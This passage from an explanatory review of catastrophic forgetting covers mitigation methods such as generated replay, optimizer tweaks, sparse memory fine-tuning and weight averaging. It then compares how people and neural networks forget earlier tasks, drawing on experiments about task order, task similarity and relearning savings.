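Replay is again among the strongest remedies, partly because a language model can write its own pseudopatterns. Robins's random inputs looked nothing like the original examples, but text that a model generates resembles the text it trained on. Marek and colleagues sample such text before fine-tuning and then minimise:

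total loss = loss on new data + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the replayed text

One test of generated replay used a model of 2 million weights that learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. Plain training destroyed each old skill, while replaying generated examples preserved them all. In a model of 205 million weights that learned from mathematical text, generated replay protected the old abilities about as well as the original data did.

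LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning in the same test. Limiting the number of weights that can change evidently does not always prevent forgetting.

Marek and colleagues also taught Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. When given only the marker that begins a text, the model produced passages resembling its original training data. Penalising the divergence on these passages almost eliminated forgetting on general-knowledge and science questions. The penalty worked equally well on text from another developer's training data. But when they trained the model to predict the other developer's text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because it was learning unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

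Replay also allows a higher learning rate, which makes fine-tuning faster. It is still limited by the extra computation it needs and by the model's spare capacity. Developers already use replay in full-sized models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding original data and data generated by the model to the fine-tuning of Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model.

Han and colleagues reduced forgetting without replay by changing one line in the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. The change prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights. Training was unstable in the eighth. Adding replay to the same change raised the figure to 80% for a Qwen model learning Korean.

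Sparse memory fine-tuning adds a large table of memory slots to the model and updates only the slots that matter most for the new text. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) chooses them by TF-IDF, a score that favours slots the new text uses often and other text uses rarely, which keeps the overlap between old and new learning small. On factual questions, the method balanced learning and forgetting better than LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such slots to existing models and reports little forgetting where ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged performance on school mathematics. Both papers focus on learning facts, which a model could often look up instead, so it is less clear how well the method would teach a skill.

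Averaging the weights of a model from before and after fine-tuning takes less computation than any of these methods, but it has been unreliable because the average of two solutions may solve neither task. In the small unit, averaging the weights (1, 1), which solve A, with (0, 1), which solve B, gives (0.5, 1), which is wrong on both tasks. When Harmon and colleagues mixed even a small share of the original weights back into three fine-tuned models, two got worse and one improved slightly. They suggest that the weights had drifted too far apart, and that averaging eight or more models, as earlier studies often did, might work better than averaging two.

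## Do people lose earlier tasks as networks do?

A plain network trained on two tasks forgets the first unless examples of both are mixed together, but people sometimes learn better one task at a time. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) taught the same two tasks to people and to networks, and the order of practice had opposite effects on them.

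### Trees in two gardens

In the main experiment, about 200 online participants decided which trees to plant in a north garden and a south garden. The trees had five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. Leafiness determined how well a tree grew in one garden, and branchiness did in the other. Participants had to work this out from the points they won or lost.

Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group did all 200 for one garden before moving to the other. A second group switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every 2, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. All four groups then took a test with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order.

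The group that practised in the longest blocks did best on the test, even though the test should have suited people who had practised in random order. Going by the effect sizes, a random member of the long-block group would outscore someone from the random-order group about 63% of the time, and someone from the group that practised in blocks of two about 71% of the time. The long-block group also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, though its members had switched gardens only once in training.

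People who practised in random order tended to blend the two rules. Suppose leafiness and branchiness each run from −2 to 2, and a person plants any tree whose two scores add up to more than zero, guessing when the total is exactly zero. They would plant a tree with 2 for leafiness and −1 for branchiness in both gardens, which is right in one and wrong in the other. Trees that score zero on the feature that matters in a garden earn nothing either way. Leaving those out, this person would still be right 80% of the time without learning two separate rules.

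Flesch and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on pictures of the trees and gardens, with 10,000 trials per task. When the gardens came in random order, the networks soon performed almost perfectly in both. When the networks trained on one garden at a time, they mastered the first, but their accuracy on it fell to chance after they learned the second. A network that judges trees by branchiness in the garden where leafiness matters is right only half the time.

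The comparison is not quite fair, since people have seen trees all their lives, whereas the networks started from random weights. A network that first learned what trees look like, without gardens or points, forgot less of the first task, but it still forgot a good deal. Prior knowledge also helped people. Those who already grouped trees by leafiness and branchiness gained most from long blocks.

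Long blocks did not improve people's test scores when the rules depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness that was hard to put into words. People still placed the boundary between good and bad trees more accurately after long blocks, but they made more random slips. Earlier studies of badminton serves, translation and mathematics had found that mixed practice worked better. However, *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* describes a second case in which blocks helped. People read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next, and the order of events depended on which café the story was set in.

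### A network that learns as people do

In 2023, Flesch and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by changing two things in a small network. One was the signal that tells the network which task it is doing. They made it "sluggish", so that it carried over some information from earlier trials:

signal now = (1 − α) × current task + α × previous signal

Suppose α is 0.8. If the gardens come in random order, the signal on a north trial averages 60% north and 40% south, because it still reflects earlier trials. In a long north block, it is 89% north after 10 trials and 99% after 20. Random order therefore gives the network a less clear signal of which garden it is in, and the higher α is, the more the network tends to blend the two rules.

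A sluggish task signal worsens performance after random practice but does not stop forgetting. To prevent that, the network also needed the Hebbian step, which ties each task signal to its own hidden units. With both changes, the network, like people, did better after long blocks than after random practice. After random practice, both made most of their extra mistakes on trees that the two rules treated differently. About 41% of the network's hidden units served a single task after blocked training, while more than 99% served neither task in particular after random practice.

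These networks had only 200 trials per task, the same as people. A plain network with the same amount of practice still forgot the first task, so the longer training in 2018 does not explain the difference. The model's success is weaker evidence, though, because its designers already knew the human results. The model also forgot more as the blocks got longer, and it needed a careful balance between its two kinds of learning. Brain imaging offers some independent support. After blocked training on the trees, frontal and parietal areas of people's brains represented the two tasks in separate patterns.

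Networks can benefit from blocks without any such changes if they learn from examples in their context. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) reports this for both language models and networks trained specifically to learn this way. Their weights stay fixed while they do this, so a second task can't overwrite the weights used for the first. People may likewise benefit from blocks partly because they can keep the current rule in mind and test it over many trials.

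### Plants on a ring

How much a network forgets also depends on how similar the tasks are, which the garden experiment did not vary. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) varied this similarity in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, where 305 people learned task A, then task B, then returned to A.

In task A, people learned where six fictional plants grew on a planet, shown as a ring. They set a dial to a plant's summer position, saw the right answer, and then did the same for winter. The winter position was always the same angle from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise. This angle was rule A. After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without any announcement that the task had changed. The new plants followed rule B, which differed between three groups:

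- In the Same group (103 people), rule B was the same as rule A.
- In the Near group (101 people), it differed by 30°, so 120° became 90° or 150°.
- In the Far group (101 people), it differed by 180°, so 120° became 300°.

After 120 trials of task B, people saw the original plants again. They were now shown the right answers for summer but not for winter, so their winter answers showed which rule they were using. Each person was paired with a network that received the same plants in the same order. The networks went through each phase of training 100 times because they learn more slowly.

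Holton and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the right position:

accuracy = 1 − error in degrees / 180

The transfer score is the change in winter accuracy from the last round of task A to the first round of task B. Suppose someone was perfect on task A and then applies its 120° rule when the right one is 150°. She is 30° off, which gives an accuracy of 0.83 and a transfer score of −0.17. In the Far group, the old rule would put her 180° off, and her transfer score would be −1. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 0.5.

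To measure interference, they fitted a mixture model to the angles between people's winter answers and the summer positions they had just seen:

distribution of angles = (1 − π) × curve around rule A + π × curve around rule B

If π is 0, the person has gone back to rule A. If it is 1, she is applying rule B to plants that never followed it.

When the two tasks had similar rules, both people and networks learned task B more easily but did worse when they returned to task A. Initial accuracy on task B was highest in the Same group and lowest in the Far group. On returning to task A, the Near networks used rule B every time, while the Far networks went back to rule A. People in the Near group also had a higher π than those in the Far group, by about 0.19.

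The effects were much smaller in people. The gap in transfer between the Same and Far groups was 0.94 for networks but about 0.24 for people. The networks applied the old rule to the new plants even when it was as wrong as it could be. People in the Far group gave answers spread all round the ring, so they seem to have dropped the old rule quickly or never relied on it.

### Why opposite rules do less damage

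It may seem odd that the most different rule caused the least forgetting. The reason lies in how the networks gave their answers. They had four outputs, which were the coordinates of the summer position and of the winter position. Take a plant at 0° in summer, with coordinates (1, 0). The last column shows how far the answer under each rule overlaps with the answer under rule A, calculated as for the inputs of the small two-weight unit:

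| Rule | Winter coordinates | Overlap with rule A (summer + winter) |
|---|---|---|
| A: 120° | (−0.50, 0.87) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Near: 150° | (−0.87, 0.50) | 1 + 0.87 = 1.87 |
| Far: 300° | (0.50, −0.87) | 1 − 1 = 0 |

When the rules are similar, the hidden patterns the network built for the old plants already give nearly the right answers for the new ones. Training reuses these patterns and rotates the winter output by 30°. But the old plants depend on the same patterns, so the network's winter positions for them also rotate by 30°.

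When the rules are opposite, reusing the old patterns helps with summer exactly as much as it hurts with winter, so the network has to build new ones. This takes longer but preserves what it learned about the old plants. Holton and colleagues found that the angle between the hidden-layer patterns for the two tasks was 0° in the Same and Near networks and 90° in the Far networks. The Far networks also used twice as many dimensions after learning task B.

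### Lumpers and splitters

People in the Near group tended either to apply rule B to the old plants or to go back to rule A, with few in between. Holton and colleagues called the first kind lumpers and the second kind splitters. Of the 80 people they classified, 38 (47.5%) were lumpers. They left out another 21 who kept using rule A throughout task B. If those 21 are included, 38% of the Near group overwrote the old rule, but they never learned a new rule that could have overwritten it.

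To imitate the two groups, they trained networks with different starting weights. If the weights into the hidden layer start close to zero, training has to build the hidden patterns, and these take on the shape of the rule. Researchers call this rich learning. If the weights start large, each plant already has its own random pattern, and the network mainly learns to read off the answers. They call this lazy learning. The numbers below are accuracies or changes in accuracy:

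| | Splitters | Lazy networks | Lumpers | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on moving to task B | −0.21 | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Winter position of a plant with no winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Summer positions in task A | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule to plants whose winter positions they had never seen. Splitters were better at remembering summer positions, which had to be memorized, so the lumpers' advantage did not come simply from trying harder. Splitters also correctly recalled whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study 90% of the time, compared with 76% for lumpers. The networks differed in the same direction on all three measures in the table. On returning to task A, rich networks had a π of 1 and lazy networks had a π of 0.2.

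The match shows that one trade-off could produce both kinds of behaviour, but not that people's brains differ in this way. Nothing in the brain obviously corresponds to the size of the starting weights, and Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, replay and networks with separate modules, and none resembled the splitters as closely as lazy networks did. That may be because the experiment took about 35 minutes, too short for sleep or the slower kinds of consolidation that those methods imitate. Nobody has yet tested whether a lumper in this task would be a lumper in another.

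### When similar tasks are harder to learn

Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, found that people learned two tasks less easily if the tasks had the same structure, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In their experiment, 54 people predicted whether seeds would grow or die. The answer depended on the amounts of sun and water for one kind of seed, and on the seed's position on a map for the other. Every trial showed both kinds of information, and people could tell from the seed which kind to use.

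For half the people, the same pattern linked the features to the outcome in both tasks. For the other half, the pattern was flipped in one task. The two tasks came in random order. During training, people with matching patterns were right 60% of the time and people with flipped patterns 67%. In a later test without feedback, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Menghi and colleagues recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce. During training, corresponding stimuli from the two tasks evoked similar activity in people with matching patterns and dissimilar activity in the others. By the test, these stimuli evoked dissimilar activity in both groups. This fits the idea that practice separates the tasks, although one of the two analyses found only a trend in the group with matching patterns (p = 0.085).

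A small network gave the same result, with matching patterns harder than flipped ones, only when the two tasks' input features partly overlapped. The network then had to separate the tasks, and it did so more slowly with matching patterns. When the tasks shared no input features, matching and flipped patterns were equally easy. When the features were identical, matching patterns were much easier, since the network could treat the tasks as one.

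Holton's Same group, by contrast, benefited most from what it had already learned. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the order of practice explains the difference, because Holton's participants learned one task at a time. Their follow-up, *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (2025), partly supports this. Mixing similar tasks again made learning harder, and practising them in blocks made it easier, but only for people who learned the sun-and-water task before the map task. In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* (Menghi, Kacar and Penny, 2021), 80 people learned two tasks one after the other, and similarity between the tasks broadly helped. Similarity therefore seems to help people who learn tasks in sequence more than people who learn both at once. The experiment with brain recordings mixed the tasks throughout, so it measured interference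 between two tasks that people were still learning, not the loss of one they already knew.

### Is the loss partial or total?

According to *Semantic Anchors Facilitate Task Encoding in Continual Learning*, catastrophic forgetting seems less common in people than in networks. For example, a surgeon who learns a new technique does not forget the old one. Forgetting is often said to be partial in people and total in networks.

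On average, the experiments support this. Plain networks fell to chance on the first garden, and the Near networks abandoned rule A entirely, while fewer than half of the people in the Near group did. But the group's average loss was partial because some people kept rule A, while the lumpers replaced it with rule B, much as the networks did.

A network can also retain more of an earlier task than its answers suggest. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on its first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on another. A little retraining on old examples can undo such a loss. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies and then on new ones whose answers overlapped with only half of the old answers. Recall of the other half collapsed,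 partly recovered without further practice, and then slowly declined.

Their explanation is that the model represents all facts partly in the same way, so training on new facts shifts all the old ones in a common direction. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 3. If the shift adds 4 to every answer that is common among the new facts, and only the wrong answer is one of these, it now scores 7 and the model gives it instead. The model still stores the old fact and can recall it if the shift goes away. The normalisation step in a transformer reverses the shift once the model has learned the new facts. The lasting loss comes from smaller changes to individual facts, which do not reverse.

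Holton's participants might also have kept rule A in some form while using rule B, but nobody tested this by giving them a hint or a reminder.

### Does the loss follow importance?

People who divide their attention while learning usually still favour valuable words, even though they remember fewer of them. Plain gradient descent does not favour valuable material in this way. What a network loses depends on how the old material relates to the new. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, the facts that collapsed were those whose answers lay outside the range of the new answers, and they were no less important than the others.

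The elastic weight consolidation method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues protects weights that are important to earlier tasks, even if nobody cares about those tasks.

The experiments on valuable words measured what people learned under load, not which words they forgot when they learned something else. No experiment seems to have given people and networks the same items with the same values, taught them a second set, and then compared what they retained of the first. Holton's task could be used for this if some plants earned more points than others.

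### When does the loss happen?

Catastrophic forgetting in networks is closer to people forgetting something they had already learned, which happens often, than to people failing to learn while their attention is divided. A network that forgets catastrophically had learned the old task, often perfectly, before losing it, whereas a student who listens for odd digits while studying a word may never learn the word properly. Comparing these two failures makes people and networks look more different than they are.

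*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated an experiment from the 1880s in which Ebbinghaus learned lists and relearned them after gaps of 20 minutes to 31 days. One person spent 70 hours on the replication, and his forgetting closely matched that of Ebbinghaus. People forget in this way even when no experimenter sets a second task, whereas a network with fixed weights forgets nothing, however much time passes. The curve also seemed to jump upwards after a day. Palit and colleagues' model recovered some of its old facts too, but through more training on new ones, so only the shapes of the curves are alike.

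It is also unknown whether people begin to lose an earlier task as abruptly as a network does. The model in Palit and colleagues' study lost access to old facts well before it had learned the new ones. Holton's participants answered questions about the old plants only after they had finished task B. Testing them halfway through task B would show when they gave up rule A, though each test would also remind them of the rule.

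### Is relearning quick?

Ebbinghaus calculated savings, the measure that Hetherington and Seidenberg later used on networks, as a share of the original learning time:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list takes 10 minutes to learn and 6 to relearn, the savings are 40%. Murre and Chessa (2022) proved in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* that this measure does not depend on how well a person first learned the material. That makes it attractive for comparing people with networks, which learn at different speeds.

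In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten tasks in turn and practiced the earlier ones again with each new task. It needed less retraining with every repetition, and by the end it had almost stopped forgetting the first task.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a language model's savings in relearning come from having known a particular fact or just from familiar words. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned invented facts, each linking a name to an answer. In one comparison run it saw the same names and answers but never the link between them, and in another it learned a wrong answer. It then trained on about 3,000 other facts and partly forgot the first ones. Over the first few steps of relearning, the odds of the right answer rose by about 19% more for facts the model had once known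 than for those whose names and answers it had seen without the link. Learning a wrong answer gave no such advantage. Relearning an old fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a completely new one.

These savings are modest, and they come from one small model that had not fully forgotten the facts. No study has measured savings in people and networks on the same material. Holton's experiment came close, but it gave no feedback on winter positions at the end, so participants could not relearn rule A. Giving that feedback would show whether lumpers and their twin networks relearn rule A faster than they first learned it.
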